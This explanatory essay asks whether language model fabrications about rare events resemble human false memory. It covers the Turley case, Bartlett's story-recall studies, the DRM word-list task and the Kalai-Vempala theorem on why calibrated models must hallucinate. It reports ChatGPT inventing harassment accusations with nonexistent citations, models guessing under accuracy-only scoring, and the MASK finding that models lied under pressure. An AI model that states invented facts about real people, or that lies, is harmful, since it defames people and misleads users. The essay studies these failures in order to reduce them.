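# Do language model fabrications about rare events follow the patterns of human false memory?

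## What is being compared, and what would count as the same pattern?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. When someone asks for rare and specific events, a model sometimes describes events that never happened, complete with names, dates and sources. People make mistakes that look similar, reporting in good faith things they never saw or did. Psychologists have studied how this happens for more than a century and have learned a fair amount about which ways of asking produce more or fewer false reports, so it would be useful to know whether the models' errors follow the same patterns.

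In the spring of 2023, Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was studying whether people could sue AI companies for libel. He asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and told it to include at least five examples with newspaper quotations. According to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023), ChatGPT gave five examples, all with realistic details and citations, but three appeared to be false. The articles cited for those three did not exist.

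One of the false stories was about Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University. In ChatGPT's version, a former student at Georgetown had accused him of harassment on a law school trip to Alaska. The output included a supporting quotation attributed to a Washington Post article of March 21, 2018. Apart from Turley's name and profession, none of this was true. Turley (2023) wrote in a newspaper column that he had never taught at Georgetown, that in 35 years he had never taken students on a trip of any kind, and that nobody had ever accused him of harassment. The Post searched for the article and could not find it. The only piece it found from that month mentioning Turley was an interview about a former student of his, with no evident connection to the accusation.

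This was an early model, so the case doesn't show how often current models fail. It is also weak evidence of how often that model failed, because repeating the question gave different results. *ChatGPT makes up stories to accuse professors of sexual misconduct* reports that The College Fix put the same question to ChatGPT and got five new accusations, apparently none of them real. When Volokh tried again, ChatGPT declined to name anyone.

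The problem persisted in later models, though. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a test in May 2025 in which DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at the same question, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models from three families, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. They then checked a random sample of individual claims against Wikipedia and a selection of web pages, and found that 68.4% were true. The sources neither confirmed nor refuted another 30.5%, so those claims are an unknown mixture of obscure truths and fabrications.

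### The terms

A *fabrication* is a specific false claim that a model states as fact, such as an event with a name and a date. Researchers disagree about whether to call such errors hallucinations, confabulations or something else. Both conditions, that the model states the claim as fact and that the claim is false, are hard to apply in practice.

A claim counts as a fabrication or a false memory only if it is false, which is harder to establish for rarer events. Psychologists avoid this problem by choosing the word list or staging the event that people see, so they know exactly what was in it. Some computer scientists avoid it by asking models about things the researchers have made up. *PhantomBench* (2026) presents evidence that a model's behaviour on non-existent concepts is a reliable proxy for its behaviour on rare real ones. Without that assumption, results on invented concepts can't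 support conclusions about real subjects such as law professors.

The model also has to state the claim as fact. A wrong name after "I'm not sure, but maybe" is a different and less dangerous kind of error, because the reader has reason to doubt it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many published hallucination rates therefore count hedged wrong answers along with fabrications, and some also count "I don't know".

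*Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline when they should, also gives credit for pointing out what is wrong with the question. A good answer to Volokh would have partly abstained, by giving the examples that stood up to checking and admitting that there were no more to offer. When the Post's reporters repeated Volokh's query, the free version of ChatGPT declined, saying that an answer would violate its content policy. That avoided a fabrication, but it is not evidence that the model could tell a real case from an invented one.

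Where a false claim comes from matters too. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model can state from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, without using a document or search. Nobody can simply look up whether the weights contain a fact, so Kim and colleagues treat a fact as accessible if some rewording of the question, with no hints added, gets the right answer. *Context* is the text a model can read while it answers, including earlier turns of the conversation.

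ChatGPT had no access to a newspaper archive when it answered Volokh, so it generated the Turley story from its weights. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could search the web, later produced the same accusation. The Post found that Bing's answer cited, among its sources, the column in which Turley explained that the accusation was false. Bing had garbled a source in its context. A person who repeats a false newspaper story has not misremembered anything, and the comparison likewise excludes errors that a model copies from a false source or makes by misreading a true one. It does include a model's own earlier false statements, even though they are also part of the context once the conversation continues, because people also build on what they said before.

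In humans, a *false memory* is a person's sincere report of an event or detail that did not occur or that they did not experience. Studies vary considerably in how they define and measure false memory, according to *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a review of attempts to suggest to people events that never happened to them.

Sincerity separates false memory from lying. Toglia, Schmuller and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception*, point out that false memories generally involve no intent to deceive, and that people often believe them about as firmly as true ones. The distinction is slightly blurred in humans, since *Research on the Effects of Lying on Memory* reports that making up a false story can later cause memory errors in the liar.

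The comparison also leaves out deliberate deception, though models are capable of something like it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made so that the listener will accept it. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say otherwise. By that measure, many leading models of the time lied readily under pressure. Volokh's question gave ChatGPT no reason to depart from its usual answer, and ChatGPT may not have had a usual answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, so by this definition it would have no belief about the date.

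A person with a false memory believes it, and the belief usually stays the same from one day to the next. It is often unclear whether a model believes anything, so the definition of fabrication leaves belief out. This difference complicates the comparison, but we can still compare the reports: what they contain, how confidently people and models make them, and what happens to them under further questioning.

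### Three patterns

The candidates for a shared pattern are these:

1. Errors fit expectation. What people and models wrongly report tends to be what one would expect of a place, an event or a story of that kind.
2. Confidence parts from accuracy. Speakers can be as sure of the false items as of the true ones.
3. Detail grows when the question comes again. This is *elaboration*: new false detail that a speaker adds to an earlier false report.

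The Turley answer has the outline of a typical scandal, with a professor, a former student, remarks on a class trip and a report in a national newspaper. But at least one detail is odd. Above the Law's *Jonathan Turley Finds A Way To Make ChatGPT All About Him* joked about the idea of a constitutional law class in Washington flying to Anchorage for a few days. Measuring how well the answer fits expectations therefore requires knowing how common each feature is among real cases, not just whether the story sounds plausible.

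The answer also expresses no doubt. It reads as a plain report with a citation, and the false examples came in the same form as the rest. But one confident error doesn't show that confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Testing that requires collecting many right and wrong answers and checking whether the speaker's confidence differs between them.

The model's answer is detailed, giving a school, a year, a destination, a quotation and a publication date. This is partly because Volokh had asked for quotations. He had also asked for five examples, and Above the Law objected that a model told to produce five will do so even if it has to make one up. It suspected him of trying to get a false result. He replied to such critics that his questions were ones an ordinary user might ask. Both can be right, because an ordinary question can still encourage invention. Memory researchers have long had the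 same worry about police interviews.

The Turley case cannot show elaboration because it consists of one answer to one question. Other exchanges from the same period are more suggestive. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* includes a conversation in which ChatGPT-3.5 produced a false claim that a man Volokh calls R.R. had pleaded guilty to fraud in 2019 and received probation and a fine. When Volokh asked to hear more, the next answer put the fine at $50,000 and included an agreement to help investigators. When he asked for the source, the answer changed the date of the plea to 2018 and included a second charge. Volokh could find no record of any prosecution. This looks like elaboration, but a request to hear more about a guilty plea takes the plea for granted and asks for detail, so it is hard to tell how much of the added detail comes from the repetition and how much from the wording.

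### How alike is alike?

Suppose models and people do show all three patterns. "Models follow the human pattern" could still mean three things of very different strength.

The weakest sense of "same pattern" is resemblance, meaning that the errors look alike. It is weak because different processes can produce similar errors. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give an example from the 2023 model GPT-4 in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. When counting the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29. They explain that 30 appears more often in text, and that a system that learned by predicting text does better when the right answer is a common one. A bias towards the usual can therefore come directly from the training task. People also lean towards the usual when they remember, but they did not acquire that tendency through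 training on next-word prediction.

A stronger claim is that the same manipulations raise and lower error rates in both people and models. There is some direct evidence for this. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 models with publicly available weights a classic false-memory task and compared the results with published human data. Participants study a list of related words (bed, rest, pillow) and later judge whether particular words were on it, including a "critical lure" (sleep) that was not. People accepted 76.5% of the lures, and models accepted 45.1%. A warning about the trick lowered acceptance by about five percentage points in both.

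These effects go in the same direction in people and models, and the warning's effect is nearly the same size in both. But people's acceptance rate was 46 points higher for lures than for unrelated new words, while models' was only 16 points higher. Most of this gap disappeared among the 21 models that could reliably tell studied words from unstudied ones, so part of it may reflect models that were bad at the task. Models also have the word list in their context during the task, so it doesn't test the parametric knowledge behind the Turley story.

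The strongest claim is that the same mechanism produces the errors in people and models. Even a shared response to a manipulation doesn't establish this. For example, in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium product. Cues that nudge people towards the premium product, such as a mention of a treat, nudged every model in the same direction. On average, they more than doubled the rate of premium choices compared with cues about practicality. The theory behind the experiment holds that such cues make people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed that shift in full, so the cues mostly didn't affect the models in the way the theory describes for people.

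"Mechanism" can mean more than one thing. Ku and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A person and a model might both need to fill a gap with something probable, but use quite different procedures to do it. The shared problem would explain why their errors look alike, but knowing it would not help much in preventing them, because most remedies act on the procedure.

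This is why resemblance alone is no basis for predicting remedies. Two patients can have the same fever and need different drugs. A remedy is a manipulation meant to make false reports rarer, such as changing the instructions or allowing "I don't know" as an answer. If several manipulations have already shifted errors in the same direction in people and in models, it is reasonable, though not certain, to expect that the next one will too. A shared mechanism would support a stronger prediction. If a remedy helps people by strengthening a particular step, such as checking where a memory came from, and models have that step, then the remedy should help models even if nobody has tried it on them yet.

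Nobody appears to have tested all three patterns in people and models with the same questions. Most of the evidence comes from separate experiments, by psychologists on people and by computer scientists on models, which limits what we can conclude from a difference between the two. Even Hou and colleagues, who set out to match their tasks to the human originals, did not test people on the text versions given to the models, so some of the gap between 76.5% and 45.1% could come from the change of format.

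## How do people come to remember things that did not happen?

In the 1910s Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had people read a strange story and then write it out from memory several times, at longer and longer intervals. He published the results in his 1932 book *Remembering*, which psychologists usually credit with the idea of *reconstructive memory*. On this view, people recall the past by rebuilding it from traces and general knowledge, rather than by replaying a recording.

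The story was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale. Two young men go down to a river to hunt seals and meet a war party in canoes. One makes excuses, including that he has no arrows, and goes home. The other joins the raid. A warrior tells him he is wounded, but he feels nothing and decides that his companions are ghosts. He returns to his village and tells everybody what happened. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. Bartlett wanted to see what educated English readers would do with a story whose order was not obvious to them.

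*Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) describes the procedure. Cambridge students, colleagues and townspeople read the story twice at normal speed, then wrote it down as best they could about 15 minutes later. They wrote it again at increasingly long intervals, in one case after ten years. Bartlett compared each person's versions to see what they had left out, changed or added.

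Accurate versions were rare. Readers garbled place names and then dropped them, and they replaced unfamiliar things with familiar ones. Seal hunting became fishing, and by the second version over half of the readers had turned the canoes into boats. When something puzzled them, they left it out or explained it, which Bartlett called rationalisation. One reader decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan and found that the story then made more sense. Others took the black thing for the dying man's breath or soul. Readers often mentioned such an interpretation to Bartlett when writing their first version, and in later versions it had replaced the original detail. They made other changes, like the one from seal hunting to fishing, without noticing.

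Bartlett thought that people fit new material into a *schema*, their organised general knowledge of what a kind of place, event or story usually contains, and rely on the same knowledge when they rebuild the material later. If he was right, people with different schemas should make different mistakes. Wagoner and a colleague found an informal example about ninety years after Bartlett's experiments, when they had pairs of people recall Bartlett's story together. Several of them added the idea that the young man was himself a ghost, which nothing in the text directly suggests and which doesn't appear in Bartlett's data. The researchers guess that it came from films such as *The Sixth Sense*, where the main character discovers at the end that he is a ghost.

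Bartlett also roughly traced where wrong details came from. He showed 20 people pictures of five military men for ten seconds each, and half an hour later asked them questions about each face. Some questions suggested details that the face did not have. People sometimes gave one man a pipe or moustache that belonged to another. About twice as often, they added a detail from outside the set, such as a familiar cap badge that none of the five men wore. Psychologists call this kind of error an *intrusion*, meaning an item that someone reports in recall although it was never part of what they experienced or studied.

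### Were Bartlett's readers just filling in gaps?

Bartlett reported hardly any statistics. He also put little stress on accuracy, because he wanted the task to resemble everyday remembering. His readers may therefore have known that they had forgotten parts of the story and made something up to complete it. Those additions would be guesses rather than false memories, which people sincerely believe.

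Gauld and Stephenson tested Bartlett's theory in 1967 by telling people to write down only what they were sure they remembered of a story. They found few errors and concluded that this cast some doubt on the theory. But their test was easy. As Wagoner points out, people wrote the story down immediately after hearing it, and the researchers counted only extreme departures from the original, so changing a canoe to a boat would not have counted as an error.

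*Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (Bergman and Roediger, 1999) was a much better test. People recalled the same story after 15 minutes, after a week and, if they could still be reached, after six months. Some got loose instructions like Bartlett's and others got strict ones. According to Wagoner, the instructions seemed to affect the first version, but a week later the two groups no longer differed. Both groups remembered less over time, and a growing share of what they remembered contained major distortions. At long delays they also added statements that had no basis in the story. Deliberately filling gaps may therefore explain some of the early errors, but not why distortion kept growing in people given strict instructions.

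Bergman and Roediger wrote that nobody had successfully replicated Bartlett's result before. Wagoner disagrees, and lists several earlier studies that he thinks the field had forgotten. In one, from 1955, the psychologist Kay read the original story aloud again after every attempt so that people could hear what they had got wrong. Even so, over six sessions, people's new versions stayed very close to their own first version, mistakes included.

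Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, played a recording of the tale to 114 Harvard students and encouraged them to use its exact words when they recalled it. The researchers divided the story into 42 statements and sorted the errors into normalisations, such as changing the seal hunt into a fishing trip; inferences, such as writing that the young man climbed into the canoe, which the story implies but never states; and importations, such as giving the warriors guns. All the students took a test 12 hours after listening, and half of them had also written the story out once, shortly after hearing it. Among students who spent the 12 hours awake, this early practice increased both accurate statements and inferences. A night's sleep had the same two effects in students who had not practised. Someone who gets more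 of a story right may therefore also be adding more to it.

A language model can show a similar drift. In a simulation reported in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, researchers trained Mistral 7B on its own reconstruction of Bartlett's story, and its retelling became more distorted.

Memory can also be accurate. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that neither Bartlett's experiments nor his theory support the view, which textbooks often attribute to him, that memory is always wrong. One of his readers still recalled two of the story's proper names ten years later. A schema can help people remember things accurately, since they have no reason to change material that already fits it. Repeated recall can help too, as researchers both before Bartlett's book and long after it found when people recalled more of a poem or a set of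 pictures over successive tests. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, attributed the disagreement with Bartlett mainly to the time between tests. People tend to improve when the tests are close together and get worse when they are far apart.

### A word that was not on the list

When researchers test memory with a story, they have to wait to see which errors people make and then argue about how serious those errors are. A list of words built around one particular error avoids both problems. James Deese used such lists in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived and extended his method in 1995. It is now called the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task, and it is the word-list task that Hou and colleagues gave to 54 language models.

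With one of the best-known lists, it goes like this:

1. The experimenter reads out 15 words, among them *bed*, *tired*, *dream*, *snooze*, *blanket*, *doze* and *yawn*. All 15 are related to *sleep*, the critical lure, which is not on the list.
2. The participants write down as many of the words as they can remember, in any order.
3. After more lists, they take a recognition test. It mixes words from the lists with new words, including *sleep*, and they say for each one whether they heard it earlier.
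4. For every word they accept, they also say whether they "remember" it, meaning that they can mentally relive hearing it, or merely "know" that it was there.

A *hit* is accepting a true item as real, such as saying yes to *bed*, and a *false alarm* is accepting a false one, such as saying yes to *sleep*. Researchers need both rates to interpret either one, because a person who says yes to everything gets every hit but also commits every possible false alarm. For the same reason, they compare false alarms to the lure with false alarms to new words unrelated to the list. If people falsely accept the lure much more often, a general readiness to say yes can't fully explain the error.

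In the first experiment in Roediger and McDermott's *Creating False Memories* (1995), students heard six lists of 12 words and recalled the missing word 40% of the time. In a second experiment, with more and longer lists, the rate rose to 55%, somewhat higher than the rate for words from the middle of the list. On a recognition test afterward, students accepted 81% of the missing words and 79% of the words they had heard, counting only lists they had already tried to recall.

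People said that they "remembered" 72% of the lures they accepted. Roediger and McDermott had expected them to say that they "knew" the lures had been on the lists, thinking the lures would only feel familiar.

The effect is very reliable. *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, a review of this research, reports that four or five related words are enough to produce it and that the false memories can last for weeks or months. Warning people about the trick makes the error less common but doesn't eliminate it. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) summarise several experiments in which people forgot more of the real words as the delay grew, while their recall of the lure stayed high or increased.

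However, lists differ a lot in how often they produce the error. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists designed to produce it. For the most effective lists, 60% or more of the participants falsely remembered the lure, but other lists produced the error far less often. A good explanation should account for these differences, as well as for how vivid the false memories are and how long they last.

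### Three accounts of what goes wrong

Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the *source monitoring* account in 1993. Source monitoring means judging where a remembered item came from, such as perception, imagination or hearsay. On this account, people work out a memory's source from what the memory is like, usually quickly and without noticing, because memories don't carry a label that gives their source. They tend to treat a memory full of sights and sounds as something they perceived, and one that includes the effort of thinking as a thought.

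Suppose a woman listening to the *sleep* list thinks of the word *sleep* around the time she hears "snooze" or "doze". Later she correctly remembers that *sleep* came up during the list, but she mistakes her own thought for the experimenter's voice. This makes the vividness of her memory less mysterious, because she did think of the word in that room, among those other words.

If this is what happens, then making people consider the source of each item should reduce false alarms. Researchers could test the same prediction on a non-human system by asking it about the same items under two sets of instructions. One would require only a yes or no, and the other would require the system to say whether each item came from the list, from its own inference or from neither. The second set should reduce false alarms more than it reduces hits. This test requires the system to have kept some information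 about where each item came from, because otherwise it would be guessing at the source.

Under Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's *fuzzy-trace theory*, by contrast, the woman need never have thought of *sleep* during the list. They propose that people store two kinds of trace at once. A *verbatim trace* preserves surface form, such as the sound of the word "bed", and a *gist trace* preserves meaning. After the list, the woman has up to 15 verbatim traces of varying quality and one strong gist, roughly "words to do with sleeping". At the test, *bed* matches both kinds of trace. *Sleep* matches only the gist, but does so about as well as any word could. If she can recall the actual words, she may notice that *sleep* wasn't one of them. Otherwise, she will probably accept it.

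Verbatim traces fade faster than gist, so the theory explains why people forget real words but still remember the lure. It also fits Bartlett's readers, who remembered that the characters travelled by water but forgot the canoes. The theory has more trouble explaining vividness, because the woman never heard or thought the word. Brainerd and Reyna answer that a strong enough gist can itself produce the feeling of reliving something.

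A stronger gist should produce more false alarms. Researchers could test this on another system by presenting lists with 5, 10 or 15 words on one theme, adding unrelated words to keep the lists the same length, and checking whether the system accepts the lure more often as the number of themed words increases. They could also check whether the effect grows when the system can no longer access the exact words.

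Roediger, McDermott and their colleagues favour *activation-monitoring theory*, which has two stages. The first happens while the woman is listening. Words are linked in memory, and hearing one partly activates the others linked to it. *Bed*, *tired* and *dream* each pass some activation to *sleep*, and after 15 such words *sleep* is highly active, whether or not she consciously thinks of it. The second stage is a source judgement at the test. When *sleep* comes to mind, she has to decide whether she heard it or only heard words related to it. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* also uses spreading activation during study and poor monitoring at retrieval to explain why these false memories can be so vivid and held so confidently.

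This theory includes most of the source-monitoring account and adds a reason why the woman comes up with *sleep* in particular. It also helps explain why some lists produce false memories more often than others. Deese had already found that a list's success depended heavily on how readily its words brought the lure to mind. It isn't enough for the lure to bring the words to mind, because the associations have a direction.

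The timing of warnings gives some support to the idea that the first stage matters. In an experiment by Roediger and colleagues, a warning before the list reduced false memories, but a warning between the list and the test had no effect. People warned in advance can look out for the missing word and note that it isn't there, but by the time of the test it is too late to do that. This is also a reason to treat the source-monitoring prediction with caution, since telling people to be careful at the test may not give them the information they need to tell a word they heard from one they only thought of.

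Activation-monitoring theory predicts that errors will depend on how strongly the studied items are linked to the lure, even if the items have no common theme. For example, a list could combine *autumn*, *leaves* and *season* with *trip*, *stumble* and *slip*. Every word is linked to the lure *fall*, but no single gist covers them all. This list should produce fewer false alarms than an equally well-linked list with one theme if the errors depend on gist, and about as many if they depend only on the links. In a language model, researchers could measure the links directly, as the amount by which each listed word raises the probability of the lure.

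Ordinary lists make it hard to test the two theories separately, because words that share a theme usually bring each other to mind as well. *How gist and association affect false memory* reports gist ratings and false recognition rates for such lists, so researchers can choose materials that differ more in gist than in association, or the reverse. Without that control, finding that a language model makes more errors on strongly themed lists would support both theories equally.

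### Do word lists tell us anything about events?

Kathy Pezdek and Shirley Lam have objected that falsely recognising a word is very different from remembering an entire childhood event that never happened. The word *sleep* is closely related to 15 words the person heard a few minutes earlier. A memory of an event includes a setting, people and a sequence of actions, and if the event is false, the person may have to supply most of these.

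In the misinformation effect, people witness something and later accept wrong details about it from another source. If a single weakness causes both this and DRM errors, people who are prone to one should also be prone to the other. *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, published in 2013, compared the two and found that they were unrelated.

*The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* did find a relationship between DRM errors and errors that people made about videos because of misleading suggestions, but it was fairly weak. After adjusting for age, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.38, so one kind of error accounted for about 5% to 14% of the variance in the other. The suggested details were related in meaning to what the videos had shown, which made the task more like a DRM list than misinformation tasks usually are. This may partly explain why this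 study found a link and the other did not.

Both studies concern misinformation, which changes the details of something people really saw, rather than whole invented events, so they bear only indirectly on Pezdek and Lam's objection. Still, if DRM scores predict so little about errors over the details of a video, it would be surprising if they predicted much about entire false events.

Roediger and McDermott reply that their experiments should have favoured accuracy, because the participants were college students remembering ordinary words in a laboratory, yet they still formed false memories. This is good evidence that vivid false memories can arise without pressure or strong emotion. It does less to show that these memories have the same causes as those formed under such conditions.

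A correlation across people is also limited evidence, because it shows whether those who are worse at one task are worse at the other, not directly whether the tasks use the same process. If nearly everybody reconstructs memories in much the same way, most of the differences between people could come from other things, such as how far they trust the person who gives them the misleading details. Unreliable scores can also hide a real link, but *False Memory ≠ False Memory* notes that DRM errors are stable over time, so the unreliability would have to be in the misinformation scores.

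The objection seems strongest against borrowing the numbers. We can infer almost nothing about how often people, or models, will invent an event from a 55% rate of false recall for words missing from a list. It is safer to use word lists to find out which changes in wording, timing or instructions make errors more common, but experiments with events are still needed to show whether the same changes matter there. Bartlett's task comes a bit closer, since his readers added whole actions and explanations to a narrative, though they were still working from a story they had read.

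## Why do language models invent facts that are rare in their training data?

Bartlett's readers had read about the canoes they later misremembered as boats, but when a language model gets an obscure event wrong, its training text may have mentioned that event only once or not at all. We therefore have to start with how training handles rare facts to explain the model's errors.

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word of existing text. It gives every possible next word a probability, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Patterns that recur throughout the text, such as English spelling and the rule that an opening bracket needs a closing one, become easy to predict. The model can then close the brackets in a sentence that nobody has written before, because the same rule applies.

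You can't work out someone's birthday from the birthdays of a million other people. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets. A program can learn to label new photographs "cat" or "dog", but no program, however advanced, can learn to label them with the pets' birthdays. A language model can learn little from other people's birthdays except that a date follows the words "her birthday is", and roughly how common each date is.

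A language model can predict text well and still write false sentences. Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala, of Georgia Tech, give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is useful, but if a program writes whole sentences this way about who ate what and where, the vast majority will be false. Kalai and Vempala proved that a good predictor must produce such falsehoods at or above a minimum rate, which depends on how many facts appear only once in its training text.

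### Counting the facts that appear once

The proof uses a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear in the log only once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next bird will be of a new species is the share of sightings that were one-offs, or 20%. This works because any of the 100 sightings could equally well have come last, and there is a 20% chance that the last one was of a species not already in the log.

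The same goes for facts in text. If 20% of the statements about people's birthdays in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of the birthday statements in more text of the same kind will be new to the model.

The proof also requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that statements it gives a probability of one in a million appear, on average, about once per million statements of real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could predict the text better by rescaling them.

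The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. About 20% of the birthday statements in real text give birthdays that the training text lacks.
2. A calibrated model gives the birthdays it was trained on about as much probability as they have in real text, which is 80%. The remaining 20% goes to statements that were not in the training text.
3. For each person, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, and nothing in the training text favours the right one. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements.

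If the model now writes birthday statements according to these probabilities, about 20% will be false. In general:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The original proof covered models that write without a prompt and never say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extends it to models that answer questions and can abstain. The paper compares writing with an easier task, sorting true statements from false ones. Half of the statements are true and half are random errors, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it assigns that statement a probability above a certain threshold. The model's error rate in writing must be at least about twice its error rate in sorting, apart from corrections like those above. In the birthday example, the model might sort statements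 about familiar birthdays perfectly, but it can do no better than chance on the other 20%. Its error rate would then be 10% in sorting, and so at least about 20% in writing.

*Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Its proof shows why the model can do no better than a coin toss on birthdays missing from the training text. Those birthdays had no influence on the model, so we can imagine that a lottery assigns them only after training has finished, too late for any model to have learned the results.

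The corrections can be large when there is little data. With 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, they come to about two percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would almost certainly be wrong at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 examples, they exceed 90 points, and the theorem no longer sets a minimum error rate. The paper also describes a calibrated method that, with enough data, would be wrong only slightly more than 20% of the time, so the minimum could not be much higher.

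The 20% is also an average over questions about famous and obscure people, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text. A person who asks only about people whose birthdays are missing will do much worse. Whenever the model gives a date, it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. DeepSeek-V3's three different wrong dates for one birthday are what one would expect from a model that is picking dates almost at random. (The birthday was Kalai's own.)

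### How well does the theorem fit real events?

Kalai and Vempala make four main assumptions: each document contains at most one fact, the training text contains no falsehoods, there are far more false statements than true ones, and no fact missing from the training text is much more likely than the other missing facts. They also assume a world that doesn't change. Some of these assumptions are unrealistic, but that mostly doesn't weaken the argument. If models must make errors even when they learn from perfect text, errors in the text should only make things worse.

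The assumption that missing facts are about equally likely matters more. It is reasonable for birthdays, but many events are partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala mention people who always eat the same lunch in the same place. A model could learn such a habit and correctly state what the person ate on a day that the training text never mentions. Similarly, a river may flood a particular village in an arbitrary year, but the season is probably easier to predict. For facts like these, the theorem gives a weaker limit or none, and a model that has learned what is usual will guess better than chance.

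The theorem also does not explain why models invent the kinds of facts that usually appear several times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala give the example of references to books and articles, most of which appear in many places because authors and publishers want people to find their work. Yet invented references were among the best-known errors of early chatbots, and the answer Volokh got from ChatGPT included three newspaper articles that did not exist. Rarity is therefore only part of the explanation, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may also be too small to store everything it was trained on.

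Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with simple models that choose each item based only on the previous one, and trained them on facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The increase was smaller than one-for-one, which the theorem allows because miscalibration also increased.

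They then trained four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. Again, fewer one-off facts meant fewer fabrications. If calibration forces a model to make errors, making it overconfident about some true facts should reduce them. To test this, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training for the smallest T5 model. Its fabrications fell by about 40%, while its accuracy when asked for particular facts stayed about the same.

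But the same late repetition made the GPT-2 models fabricate more. They improved by 8–10%, but only when the repetition came at the start. Today's chatbots are built more like GPT-2 than like T5, so this isn't a dependable remedy. The link between fabrication and facts that appear only once in the training data is better supported, though only in models far smaller than current ones.

### Why doesn't later training stop the guessing?

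The lower limit applies to *base models*, which have only been through pretraining. A system that never fabricates is easy to build. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program would predict ordinary text very badly, but a chatbot doesn't need to predict text perfectly. In *post-training*, developers train a base model further to make it a useful assistant, and they could teach it to abstain when it lacks the answer.

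According to the paper, language models have an incentive to invent facts because most of the tests developers use to compare them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365. Of the ten widely used tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

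OpenAI's results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions, show how this can hide a large difference:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks slightly ahead of GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about 24% right, compared with 46% for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

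This is good evidence that accuracy is a bad measure of fabrication, and that a newer model can abstain much more while losing few correct answers. It is weaker evidence that the scoring caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. A better test would train copies of one model under different scoring rules, including rules that state a penalty for errors.

The paper compares models to students who bluff in an exam. If the comparison is right, it counts against treating fabrications as a kind of false memory, since a student who bluffs knows that the answer is a guess. Bartlett's experiments raised the same worry, because the people in them may have been knowingly filling gaps. With a model, researchers can at least look inside it for a difference between facts it can supply and facts it can't.

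### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Each layer of a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break these lists into *features*, patterns that each tend to become active for a particular kind of content. They tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every one wrong.

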